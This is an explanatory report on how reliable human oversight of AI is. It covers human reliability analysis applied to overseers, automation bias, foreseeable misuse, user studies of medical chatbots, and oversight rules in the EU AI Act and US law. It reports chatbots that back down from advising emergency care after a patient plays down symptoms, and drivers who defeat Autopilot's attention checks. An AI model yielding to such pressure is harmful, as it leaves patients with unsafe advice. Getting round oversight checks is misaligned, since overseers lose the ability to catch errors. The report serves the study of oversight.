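Suppose an analyst applies HEART to the overseer who had 54 seconds for each output. The analyst treats the overseer's checking as a routine, rapid task with a nominal error rate of 0.02. The overseer is moderately short of time, and a colleague rechecks some of her approvals.

| Condition | Maximum effect | Proportion | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage of time | 11 | 0.4 | (11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 = 5 |
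| Lack of independent checking | 3 | 0.5 | (3 − 1) × 0.5 + 1 = 2 |

The error probability is 0.02 × 5 × 2 = 0.20. If the analyst defines an error as approving a wrong output, she will miss one wrong output in five. The definition matters because a single probability can't cover both misses and false alarms.

HEART also gives a range for the nominal rate, in this case 0.007 to 0.045, which would put the result between 0.07 and 0.45. That range doesn't include the uncertainty in the analyst's judgements. If the proportion for time were 0.2 or 0.6 instead of 0.4, the result would be 0.12 or 0.28.

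The choice of generic task matters even more. Comparing a medical summary with a remembered conversation arguably isn't a low-skill task. HEART has another category for complex tasks that require a high level of comprehension and skill, with a nominal error rate of 0.16. The same two conditions would then give 1.6, which the analyst would have to record as 1. This would mean that the overseer misses every error, which is hard to believe if they read the outputs at all.

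The original figure may also include time pressure twice, because the generic task is already "rapid". Bell and Holroyd list such double counting among HEART's weaknesses.

### SPAR-H

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's method, SPAR-H, gives analysts fewer choices to make. It divides work into diagnosis, with a base error rate of 0.01, and action, with a base rate of 0.001. Analysts then rate eight factors: available time, stress, experience and training, complexity, the design of the equipment and its displays, procedures, fitness for duty, and work processes. Boring and Blackman of Idaho National Laboratory explain that some of these factors can lower the error rate as well as raise it, whereas HEART's conditions only raise it. SPAR-H also has a correction that keeps probabilities below 1. If N is the base rate and F is the product of the factors' multipliers, the corrected probability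 is NF / [N(F − 1) + 1]. With a base rate of 0.01 and multipliers whose product is 200, simple multiplication would give an impossible probability of 2, but the corrected figure is 0.67. Analysts following the NRC's step-by-step guide then account for dependence, meaning that one failure can make another more likely, which is a step HEART doesn't have.

### Why human and AI error rates can't simply be multiplied

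Suppose an AI system errs in 5% of cases, and a person working alone on similar cases misses 10% of errors. It is tempting to multiply the two and conclude that only 0.5% of outputs will contain an undetected error. The correct calculation is

undetected errors = P(AI is wrong) × P(person misses it, given that the AI is wrong)

The second probability equals 10% only if the AI's errors are no harder for her to catch than the ones in her test. If she misses 60% of the errors the AI actually makes, the result is 0.05 × 0.60 = 3%. In 1,000 outputs, 30 errors would get through instead of 5.

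A blurred scan may mislead both the AI and the radiologist, so the AI's errors would be concentrated in the cases she also finds difficult. Automation bias and complacency can raise her miss rate further. A rate of 60% is plausible, because even very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment gave the wrong rating in more than half the cases where the suggested rating was wrong.

Dependence between human and AI errors can also reduce the danger. If an AI system makes mistakes that no person would make, the overseer may catch nearly all of them, and multiplying the separate error rates would overstate the danger. An organisation therefore has to measure how often she catches this system's errors, which is also the hit rate used in the joint accuracy formula.

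An AI system's accuracy alone doesn't determine how much human checking it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. For both to reach 76% reliability, humans had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

SPAR-H uses THERP's five levels of dependence, which range from zero to complete. At the "high" level, the chance of a second failure is halfway between its independent value and certainty, so a 10% miss rate becomes (1 + 0.10) / 2 = 55%. That is close to the 60% in the example, but analysts choose the level by asking whether the same crew took both actions, how close together the actions were in time and place, and whether there were new cues. Those questions suit two successive human errors in a control room, but they don't cover how persuasive an AI's answer is or whether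 the AI and the overseer find the same cases hard.

### How accurate the estimates are

In 1997, Barry Kirwan and colleagues published the largest of the early tests of HEART. Thirty practitioners each estimated error rates for 30 tasks whose true rates the researchers knew. Ten used HEART, ten used THERP and ten used a third method, JHEDI. Bell and Holroyd report that estimates from all three methods correlated significantly with the true rates, and that no method did better than the others.

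Results were more mixed for individual practitioners. According to HFIDTC, 23 of the 30 produced estimates that correlated significantly with the true rates. The highest precision score for HEART was about 77%. Studies of this kind usually count an estimate as precise if it is within a factor of ten of the true rate. By that standard, the estimate of 0.20 for the overseer would be precise whether she missed 2% of errors or all of them. A factor of ten may be tolerable when a nuclear engineer is comparing risks of one in a thousand and one in a million, but it is too wide for deciding whether an overseer is worth having.

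Analysts also disagree. Bell and Holroyd warn that two people using HEART could calculate very different probabilities for the same task. Their worked example, in which an inexperienced operator has to unlearn an old technique and misjudges the risk, gives an error probability of 0.11. HFIDTC's version adds conflicting objectives and low morale, and the probability rises to 0.27. Neither list of conditions is obviously wrong. Ekanem (2013), in *A Model-Based Human Reliability Analysis Methodology (Phoenix Method)*, lists a lack of consistency and reproducibility among the reasons results in the field vary.

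Multiplication causes a further problem when conditions overlap. Groth (2009), in *A Data-Informed Model of Performance Shaping Factors*, found such overlaps in almost every set of factors, although few methods allowed for them. For example, an overseer who is short of time is usually also stressed, so an analyst who multiplies by both factors may count part of the same effect twice. Researchers have not settled how best to combine the factors. The NRC has funded PNNL, a US government laboratory, to examine the basis for how the NRC's newer method, IDHEAS-ECA, combines them.

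### Numbers from other work and other decades

The main objection to using these methods for AI oversight is that their numbers come from other kinds of work, much of it done decades ago. Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024), in *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*, accept that an analyst could fit AI into existing factors such as complexity, training or the design of displays. But they would prefer new task types and factors, because nobody set the values of the existing factors with AI in mind. They also point out that an analysis can soon go out of date if the AI system keeps learning, and that AI can affect reliability indirectly, for instance by changing the status of a profession.

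Skogstad and colleagues are especially worried about jobs in which people rarely act but must take control in an emergency. An analyst could easily be too optimistic about these jobs, because reliance grows gradually, with no particular moment when the overseer stops being effective.

Williams has tried to answer the complaint about age. In *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (2016), Bell and Williams searched about 25,000 papers and other sources and found 180 with usable data on HEART's conditions. They kept 32 of the 38 conditions unchanged, revised six and added two. The new conditions are distraction, which can multiply errors by up to 4, and time of day, with errors about 2.4 times as likely at 3 a.m. as at 4 p.m.

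This is weaker support than it seems. Bell and Williams kept a condition if new evidence supported it or if they found nothing to contradict it. They admit that nobody has systematically studied some of the 32 conditions, such as conflict between short-term and long-term goals. Revised values can also rest on little evidence. They raised the multiplier for each unnecessary extra team member from 1.03 to 1.2 largely because of one study, in which people were more likely to fail a driving test when another candidate was present. Williams invented the method and his company helped to fund the review, so an independent check would be stronger evidence.

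Bell and Williams argue that the sizes of the effects are still uncertain, but that it is clear that the conditions matter and which matter more. For example, they put the effect of time pressure at about 11 and that of boredom at about 1.4. Even if both figures are inaccurate, a manager with money for one improvement would probably do better to give overseers more time than to make the work more interesting.

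The hurried overseer example shows why a ranking of remedies can be right even when the numbers behind it are wrong. Removing the time shortage would cut her error probability from 0.20 to 0.04, while full independent checking would cut it only to 0.10. An error in the nominal rate would not change this order, because the rate multiplies both results equally. The proportion for time, set at 0.4, could also be much too high, since independent checking would be the better choice only if the true proportion were below 0.1.

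However, the order of the conditions isn't completely stable. Bell and Williams raised the effect of inconsistent displays and procedures from 1.2 to 3, which moved it from near the bottom of the list to the same level as a lack of independent checking. Kirwan's validation study doesn't establish the order either, because its practitioners estimated error rates for different tasks, and they could rank those tasks correctly without ranking the conditions within one task correctly.

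HEART's ranking also has no separate condition for a confident wrong suggestion from a machine. The nearest is probably the mismatch between perceived and real risk. The mammogram experiment gives some idea of how large an effect such a condition might have. Radiologists' error rates were three to four times as high when the suggested rating was wrong as when it was right. That overstates the harm, since the comparison is with good advice instead of no advice, but even a doubling of the error rate would rank wrong suggestions well above boredom. Gaube and colleagues propose that detecting an AI system's errors depends on how detectable they are, how capable the overseer is and how well the available interventions work. These could be a starting point for a list of factors specific to AI.

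### Recent attempts with automated systems

In a 2026 conference paper, *Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents*, Jafarli and Al-Douri applied a newer method called Phoenix to the second 737 MAX crash, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. They divided the crew's response into five tasks: holding the control column, disengaging the autopilot, disengaging the autothrottle, switching off the electric trim motor, and trimming the aircraft by hand. For each task, they traced possible failures back to causes such as stress and poor training. In the first task, high stress and degraded attention raised the probability of one type of failure from 0.00029 to 0.0008.

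Jafarli and Al-Douri found the highest overall error probability for trimming by hand and the lowest for holding the column and switching off the motor. They considered this reasonable because the crew had succeeded at the latter two tasks. But they rated the conditions after reading the accident reports, so the match between their estimates and the crew's performance does not show whether the method could have predicted the crash. MCAS was also a fixed software function rather than a system that learns, and they leave the failure modes and error probabilities of AI itself to future work.

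*HRA Methods Compared for AI-Assisted Operations*, an online guide, compares three methods of human reliability analysis for nuclear plants where AI assists the operators. It recommends using one to find the dangerous scenarios, IDHEAS-ECA to work out how people might fail in them, and then SPAR-H to calculate a probability. According to the guide, IDHEAS-ECA is the easiest to extend to AI because it already covers teamwork between crew members. All the probabilities in the guide are illustrative, since no empirical data on AI in nuclear operations existed as of April 2026.

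Many organisations that oversee AI could collect their own data instead. Nuclear engineers needed tables because serious emergencies are too rare to provide enough data, but a hospital may review thousands of AI drafts a month. If it planted 100 realistic errors among them and its doctors missed 20, it could estimate their miss rate at 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13% to 29%. That range is far narrower than a factor of ten, and the estimate already includes the effect of any dependence between the doctors and the AI, provided that the planted errors resemble the AI's real ones. HEART would still be useful before the hospital starts using the tool, when it has no data, and for emergencies it can't safely stage.

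## Intended use and what people actually do

Every safety estimate assumes a particular use, but people find other uses for a system or skip steps that its designers expected them to follow. For example, a hospital can plant errors in an AI tool's draft notes to measure how often its doctors miss them. If a doctor starts asking the tool which drug to prescribe, that miss rate doesn't apply to its answers about drugs.

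### Who decides what a system is for

The technical report defines intended use as "use in accordance with information provided with a product or system" or, where there is no such information, "by generally understood patterns of usage" (clause 3.22, Bureau of Indian Standards edition). The definition comes from ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises committees on including safety in standards.

The fallback applies only if the supplier provides no information. It suits a hammer, which rarely comes with a manual because everybody knows what it is for. It could also cover asking a chatbot about symptoms. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll by KFF, a health research organisation, in which 32% of American adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. But a supplier could make this use unintended by adding a line saying that its chatbot is not for medical advice, even if just as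 many people kept asking it about their symptoms.

That line would affect testing, because clause 3.44 defines validation as confirming that a system fulfils the requirements for a specific intended use. A supplier could validate its chatbot thoroughly without looking at any medical questions. The list of terms also doesn't help to decide how common a use must be to count as a "pattern", because its entry for that word comes from a vocabulary for surface chemical analysis and is about features that help to recognise something.

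The nearest term in the EU AI Act is "intended purpose". The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines this as the use the provider intends, as set out in the instructions, the technical documentation and any "promotional or sales materials and statements". A company that advertised its chatbot as a health adviser would therefore find it hard to rely on a disclaimer in the manual. The definition does not fall back on common patterns of use.

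The EU AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that doesn't accord with a system's intended purpose but may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 3*). This differs from misuse in the sense of over-reliance. A doctor who signs the tool's drafts without reading them misuses it in the Act's sense only if the provider intended her to read them.

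The law firm White & Case objects in its *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) that the Act's definition of foreseeable misuse doesn't explain whose intention counts. The definition of intended purpose seems to settle this, since it refers to the provider's intention. "Reasonably foreseeable" is harder to define, because almost any misuse looks foreseeable after it has caused an accident.

### Why predictable departures are the designer's concern

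Someone who ignores the instructions may well deserve the blame for what follows, but safety engineers can still plan for it. Suppose 50,000 doctors use a drafting tool and, on a busy day, one in a hundred signs a note without reading it. Each of those 500 doctors could have read the note. The designer can't choose for them, but knows roughly how many will do the same tomorrow and can reach all 50,000 with one change to the software.

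In its guidance *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) similarly tells medical device manufacturers to look for hazards in uses they could have anticipated, including inappropriate habits.

The guidance, which is not binding, ranks the remedies in an order taken from ISO 14971, a risk management standard. Manufacturers should first try to remove the hazard through design, for example with a connector that doesn't fit the wrong part. The next best option is a protective measure, such as a guard or an alarm. Written warnings and training come last, because users may not have the label at hand and people forget what they learned.

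The guidance defines a use error as something a user does or fails to do that the manufacturer didn't expect, and that leads to a result the user didn't expect. The result must also be one that did or could cause harm, and device failure can't be its only cause. The term "use error", unlike "user error", leaves open whether the person or the design was at fault.

Abnormal use is an intentional act or omission that amounts to a violation, recklessness or sabotage and is "beyond reasonable means of risk mitigation or control" through design. IEC 62366-1, an international standard that FDA's *Human Factors* lists as recognised, makes much the same distinction.

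A doctor who signs notes unread may be reckless, but if the "sign" button sits above the text, the designer could move it below, so the last part of that definition means her behaviour would not count as abnormal use. Inventing a consultation to bill for it probably would, since rearranging the buttons would not stop a determined fraudster.

### What fifteen users can show

According to the FDA guidance, manufacturers can't identify many use errors until they watch people use the device. It recommends a final test of the finished design with at least 15 people from each distinct group of users, so a device for both nurses and patients would need at least 30. The manufacturer's employees should almost never take part. Participants attempt every task in which a mistake could cause serious harm, with dim lighting or distractions if real users would face them. They can read the instructions,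 but the testers don't tell them to.

A test with fifteen people will probably reveal a common problem but not a rare one. A difficulty that affects one user in ten has a 79% chance of appearing at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁵), while one that affects one user in a hundred has only a 14% chance. A test in which no serious errors appear is therefore weak evidence that they are rare. The test is better at showing why people make mistakes, which designers need to know.

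An accuracy benchmark scores a model's answers to a fixed set of prewritten questions, so it can't show how people actually use the model. A medical exam question typically includes the patient's age, history and relevant symptoms, but a patient at home has to decide what to type, understand the reply and act on it. Any of these steps could go wrong even if the model can answer every exam question correctly.

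### The Oxford study

Andrew Bean, Adam Mahdi and colleagues at the University of Oxford measured how much performance is lost when people use a model. They posted a preprint in 2025 and published the study in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. According to the Reuters report in Newsmax's *Study* (2026), the team worked with doctors to write ten medical scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain, and recruited 1,298 people in Britain.

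Each participant had to work out what might be wrong and what to do about it, such as calling an ambulance or treating the problem at home. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members used whatever they normally would, mainly Google. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

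| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | Less than 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Less than 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure.

The 60-point drop in the first row happened in the exchange between person and model, since the models could name the condition when they had the whole scenario. A benchmark could not have caught this problem. It could have caught the one in the second row, where the models alone chose the wrong course of action in almost 44% of cases, so even perfect communication would have left many people with bad advice about what to do.

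About half of the mistakes seemed to come from what people typed, according to *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, a New York Times article carried by CNA. One participant reported severe stomach pains lasting an hour but gave too little detail about their severity, location and frequency. The model suggested indigestion, but the scenario described gallstones. The researchers examined only about 30 conversations in detail, so the proportion is rough if it comes from those.

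Small differences in wording also changed the advice participants got. Two participants described the same bleed on the brain, and both mentioned a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The one who wrote "worst headache ever" got advice to go to hospital. The other called the headache "terrible" and got advice to lie down in a dark room.

The New Indian Express' *AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds* reports that some people misunderstood or ignored good advice. This is partly understandable, since the models frequently mixed accurate guidance with poor recommendations, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Study*. One model gave an emergency telephone number with too few digits.

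CNA calls the missing symptoms "user error", but they better fit the FDA's idea of a use error. Someone without medical training can't be expected to know that the location of a pain helps distinguish gallstones from indigestion. Bean asked whether the model is partly responsible for knowing what to ask, as a doctor would. The participants were also working from written descriptions of someone else's symptoms. A person in real pain might describe it more fully, or might feel too ill to type much.

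### Newer models and simulated patients

OpenAI replied that it had retired the model in the study and that, by its own figures, current ChatGPT models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with newer models and members of the public, although the Oxford team plans similar studies in other countries and languages.

*Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had already reported a similar result in Germany, using data from March 2024. Six hundred people judged how urgent a case was, saw advice from either ChatGPT or a symptom-checking app called Ada, and judged again. Their accuracy went from 54.8% to 54.2% with ChatGPT and from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada.

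The researchers had entered the symptoms themselves, so participants leaving out symptoms can't be the only difficulty. Either people didn't make good use of ChatGPT's advice, or the advice wasn't much better than their own judgement. The second explanation is plausible. A review by Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025), *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, reported accuracy on such decisions of 57.8% to 76.0% for language models and 47.3% to 62.4% for laypeople. Ada's success doesn't show that patients could answer its questions correctly, because the researchers answered them.

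Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, tested newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four invented patients, who each open with a vague message such as "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning". In 9 of the 12 combinations of patient and model, the first reply recommended home care before the patient had answered any questions. The vomiting patient was a diabetic who had skipped insulin and whose life may have been in danger, but none of the models began by asking about long-term illness or medication.

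Eight of the 12 first replies included at least three questions about urgency, which fits OpenAI's claim, but several put the questions after the advice, where a sick person might never read them. When the opening message was "chest hurt", all three models started with emergency warnings and questions. The danger seems to lie in messages that sound harmless. These results illustrate the problem, but four cases run once per model are too few to estimate how common it is.

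OpenAI launched a consumer health tool, ChatGPT Health, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports that the tool sent 52% of emergency cases to less urgent care than they needed. When the case description included family or friends playing down the symptoms, its advice on borderline cases often became less urgent. The exact rates may depend partly on how the researchers presented the cases. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reran part of the test on other models, sometimes using messages written as a patient would write them, and argues that the exam-like format contributed to the failures. It did not include ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in the researchers' region.

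Patients play down their own symptoms. *SIM-UT* (2026) ran simulated conversations of up to ten turns with medical chatbots on WhatsApp. In one example, a chatbot correctly recommended emergency care, then withdrew the recommendation after the simulated patient played down the symptom without adding any new facts. A benchmark that scored only the first answer would have marked the chatbot correct.

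Testing a chatbot with simulated patients is cheaper than testing it with real ones, but simulated patients may be too cooperative to replace them. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) found that simulated users disclose more information than real users and are more easily satisfied, so tests with them can overestimate how well a chatbot performs. Failures found with simulated patients are still worth fixing, but passing these tests is weak evidence that a chatbot will work for a tired person who types four words.

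### Driver assistance outside its design conditions

Tesla's Autopilot controls steering and speed, but the driver has to supervise it constantly. In May 2016, a Tesla using Autopilot hit a lorry crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, closed its investigation without identifying a defect trend. By then, Tesla had introduced a "strike out" rule, under which drivers who ignored its alerts could lose Autopilot for the rest of the drive. The National Transportation Safety Board was more critical of the design, which had let the driver use Autopilot in ways that Tesla's guidance warned against.

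After more crashes, NHTSA opened another investigation in August 2021. Fortune (2022) reported that the agency found many cases in which drivers had their hands on the wheel, as Tesla required and its system checked, but still did nothing to avoid the crash. In crashes with video, drivers should have seen the emergency vehicles ahead an average of eight seconds before impact, more than twice the average takeover time in experiments.

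NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, having identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver played an apparent role. It described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what the system could do. It also concluded that Tesla's checks on drivers' engagement were too weak for a system with such "permissive operating capabilities". Tesla had already recalled its cars in December 2023 and, according to NHTSA, accepted in its filing that Autopilot's controls may be insufficient in certain circumstances.

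Tesla told drivers to supervise the car, and the car reminded them, but the evidence suggests that warnings don't reliably keep drivers attentive. Reminders didn't prevent the thirteen fatal Autopilot crashes or the crashes in the Volvo test-track experiments. The fatal crashes alone don't show that Autopilot is more dangerous than ordinary driving, because that would require comparing the distances driven.

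The recall changed the software in more than two million cars. Quartz reported in April 2024 that NHTSA had begun to investigate whether the change was adequate, partly because updated cars had crashed. Those crashes alone can't show whether it was, since even a good remedy would prevent only some crashes. Comparing crashes per mile before and after the update would be more informative.

According to InsideEVs, some drivers defeated the checks on purpose by jamming an orange or a ball into the steering wheel of older Teslas, so that the car registered the pressure of a hand. Tesla dealt with the trick in later models, which means that it could always have been controlled through design, even though it looks like abnormal use because it was deliberate and reckless.

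A manufacturer could go further and let the system run only on roads that suit it. This would annoy careful drivers who use the system safely on other roads, and their loss matters too. But the restriction would also work on drivers who never read a warning.

### When the supplier names few uses

Autopilot had a stated purpose, but the supplier of a general-purpose chatbot may name few specific uses for a system that can draft a poem or screen job applicants. Bertuzzi (2025), in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, points out that the term "intended purpose" fits such systems poorly. Some suppliers were already excluding high-risk uses in their acceptable-use policies to reduce their exposure to regulation.

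A longer version of the article, published in CEE Legal Matters as *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, describes a hypothetical case in which Microsoft forbids customers to use its assistant, Copilot, to filter job applications. If someone at a company uses it to screen CVs anyway, the company may have changed the system's purpose and unknowingly become the provider of a high-risk system. One lawyer called these provisions a potential "massive time bomb".

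The exclusion would move responsibility to the company, which is less able than Microsoft to test or change the model, and applicants would still face the same software. Under the Act's definitions, a use that the supplier excludes can still be foreseeable misuse, and a supplier that has written a policy against a use would find it hard to argue that the use was unforeseeable.

No supplier can recruit 15 representative users for each of a thousand uses. The FDA guidance sensibly sets priorities by how severe the harm could be, because the probability of a use error is so hard to estimate. Chatbot suppliers also have an advantage over most device makers, because they can see from conversation logs what people actually ask. They could start with common uses in which a mistake might seriously injure somebody, such as answering health questions.

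### Do expectations and labels help?

Most of the technical report's remedies involve giving people information. Clause 9.11.2 calls for managing people's expectations so that they don't lose trust when a system fails to meet unrealistic ones. Clause 9.11.3 recommends a label that tells people they are dealing with an AI system and what it is for. The label should also cover the model's risks and limitations, how often the developer retrains it, the date of its last performance assessment, and the source and date of its training data.

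A hospital choosing between two products could use all of this, whereas a patient with stomach pain can't do much with the date of the training data. A statement of risks might make her more cautious, but she wouldn't learn from it that she should mention where the pain is.

"Realistic capability", which suppliers should make clear under clause 9.11.2, is also ambiguous. A supplier labelling a chatbot from the Oxford study could truthfully say that the models identified 94.9% of conditions, or that people using them identified fewer than 34.5%. The first figure would encourage the unrealistic expectations that the clause is meant to prevent, but suppliers can get the second only by testing with users.

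There is little direct evidence on whether people read such information about AI. *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) is an exploratory survey in which 115 people saw 15 chatbot answers to health questions, seven of them with a disclaimer. The disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion. The survey can't isolate these effects, because the disclaimers differed in wording and weren't varied independently of the answers' accuracy. It also recorded only what people said they would do. Participants trusted the inaccurate answers less on average, but 36% accepted an inaccurate answer about a headache with disturbed vision.

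In *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people about their past behaviour. Of these, 63 had used chatbots for health information. About half of those 63 followed the advice, and only about a fifth checked it against another source. Both rates were lower than for search engines and health websites, so some people may not have checked the advice because they had already dismissed it. The percentages are rough because the survey included so few chatbot users, and it doesn't show whether any of them had read a warning. Still, chatbots often advise people to check with a professional, and these figures don't suggest that most do.

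The alternative is to change the chatbot so that the patient doesn't need the label. Hua and colleagues repeated their 12 conversations with a short instruction telling the model not to give advice until it had asked the questions most likely to change the urgency. The number of first replies that gave home-care advice fell from 9 of 12 to none. The instruction only partly fixed the problem. In the vomiting case, only one of the three models began by asking about long-term illness or medication, the question that would have uncovered the missed insulin.

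## Human oversight as a legal requirement

Chatbot suppliers can mostly decide how far to design around their users' mistakes. The European Union's AI Act will limit that choice for "high-risk" systems. A system can count as high-risk because of what it does, such as screening job applicants or assessing credit, or because it belongs to a product that already needs outside certification, as many medical devices do. A tool that only drafts a doctor's notes may fall outside both groups.

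The Act splits responsibility for oversight between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system, identify safeguards for the deployer to put in place, or do both. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital could therefore buy a well-designed system and still break the law by assigning oversight to a junior employee who has no authority to overrule the system.

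Neither article sets a numerical standard for "effectively", such as a share of errors that overseers must catch or a limit on how many outputs they can check in an hour. Article 14 requires only that the system enable oversight "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider could comply even if the overseers then approved every output without reading it.

### Five abilities

Article 14 lists five things that overseers must be able to do, and most of them depend as much on the overseer's job and employer as on the software.

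An overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and deal with unexpected behaviour. Someone overseeing a recruitment tool would need to know which applications it tends to misjudge, for example those with career breaks or foreign qualifications. She would have to look at many decisions together, since no single rejection would reveal the pattern. Her employer would have to get error rates from the provider and probably also run its own tests, because a provider can only pass on the weaknesses it has found.

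She must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is the weakest of the five, because people can know about a bias and still have it. The physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had 20 hours of AI training, and those who saw flawed advice still scored 14 points lower. To resist the bias, she needs time to form her own view, and how much time she has depends on the deployer's quotas. But Article 14 puts the duty on the provider, which could do no more than display a warning about over-reliance.

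Interpreting an output correctly can require facts that aren't in the manual. Suppose a tool that looks for bleeding in head scans flags 90% of scans that show a bleed and 10% of those that don't. In a hospital where 5% of scanned patients have a bleed, only about 32% of flagged scans would show one. Where 20% have a bleed, about 69% would. The flag looks the same in both hospitals, so the overseer has to know how common bleeds are among patients scanned at her hospital, and someone there has to work out that rate and tell her.

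The fourth ability is to disregard, override or reverse the output "in any particular situation". A button provides this only in a narrow sense, because working conditions can discourage people from using it. A case manager at naviHealth could presumably overrule the algorithm for a frail patient, but doing so would count against her if her target was to stay within 1% of its predictions. A tired overseer will also accept more outputs if accepting one takes a single click and rejecting it takes a written justification.

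Finally, she must be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Stopping the system affects every patient in the queue, whereas an override affects only one, so she needs to know that her managers will support her if the alarm turns out to be false. The hospital also needs enough staff to do the work by hand, or she may reasonably decide that a faulty system is better than none. For AI agents, the hard part is reaching a safe state, since stopping one can leave a job half done.

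### The two-person check

Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a database, has an extra safeguard. The deployer can't act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The word "separately" matters a lot. If each person would wrongly confirm 20% of false matches and their mistakes were independent, both would confirm only 4%. But they may find the same blurred images difficult. If the second person confirms 60% of the false matches that fooled the first, both would confirm 12%. Two people who discuss the match first, or can see each other's answers, would probably do worse still.

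The requirement for two separate checks doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in those settings could lead to an arrest or a refused entry, so the exception could remove the second check where a mistake does the most harm. The reason for the exception is presumably urgency, since two checks take longer than one. Urgency better justifies skipping the second check during a manhunt than in an asylum application that takes months.

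### Later dates and missing standards

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in certified products, they now start on 2 August 2028. The Omnibus did not change the five abilities or the deployer's duty to assign competent people.

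The Act covers a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. The same exemption applies to new units of the same model. A private clinic could in theory still be using an unchanged 2027 model in 2035 without these duties applying. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

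The Omnibus also allows the Commission to limit Article 14 for certified products where other EU law already gives equivalent protection. This applies to the provider's duties but not to the deployer's duties under Article 26, so a hospital would still have to assign competent overseers. Providers and deployers of any AI system now have a softer duty to "support the development" of their staff's AI literacy, without having to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

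The duties were delayed partly because the supporting standards were late. They matter because regulators presume that a provider who follows a harmonised European standard meets the legal requirements it covers. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies to cover ten subjects, including human oversight, by April 2025. In July 2026 the European Union still cited the delay in the standards as grounds for postponing the duties. ISO and IEC published a technical specification on the controllability of AI systems, ISO/IEC TS 8200, in 2024 and have started work on guidance for human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105. Neither gives a provider that presumption unless the EU adopts it as a harmonised standard.

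A standard could supply the numbers that the Act lacks, for instance by requiring providers to test how many planted errors typical overseers catch. It could also reduce oversight to a checklist, with items such as a stop button and a training certificate. An inspector can check these quickly, but they don't show whether anybody notices mistakes.

### Control as taking over

Clause 9.4 of ISO/IEC TR 24028, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, treats human control mainly as the ability to take over from a system. It says that developers can make a system controllable by giving an operator a reliable way to do so. This corresponds roughly to the last two abilities in Article 14, overriding and stopping. The clause doesn't mention automation bias or what an operator needs to notice that she should take over, so a developer could follow it exactly and still have an operator who fails to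 notice.

Clause 9.4 raises the question of "who is offered what control over whose AI systems", which Article 14 mostly leaves to other parts of the Act. A hospital's scan tool may come from one company, run on a model from another and sit inside a third company's software. The radiologist can ignore the tool's output, but perhaps only the model's developer can correct the fault behind it. If nobody settles in advance who controls what, each company may expect another to act.

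Under the clause, decision makers also need real autonomy over the final decision, and domain experts need a way to give feedback that improves the system. For example, a radiologist might notice that a tool has learned to recognise the portable scanner used for very ill patients instead of the illness. The abilities listed in Article 14 cover detecting such a fault but not reporting it to the developer, though one report could protect patients in every hospital that uses the tool.

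### Human review in American law

American rules on human review tend to cover particular decisions. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting an AI tool deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or other competent health professional must decide, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The law is more specific than Article 14 because it names what the reviewer must consider. A reviewer could hardly consider all of this in 1.2 seconds, the average time per claim reported at Cigna. But the law sets no minimum review time or maximum number of claims per hour, so an insurer could still make careful review difficult.

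In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which requires federal agencies to provide suitable human oversight and training for their "high-impact" uses of AI, and a fail-safe where practicable. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements for a particular system by giving written reasons.

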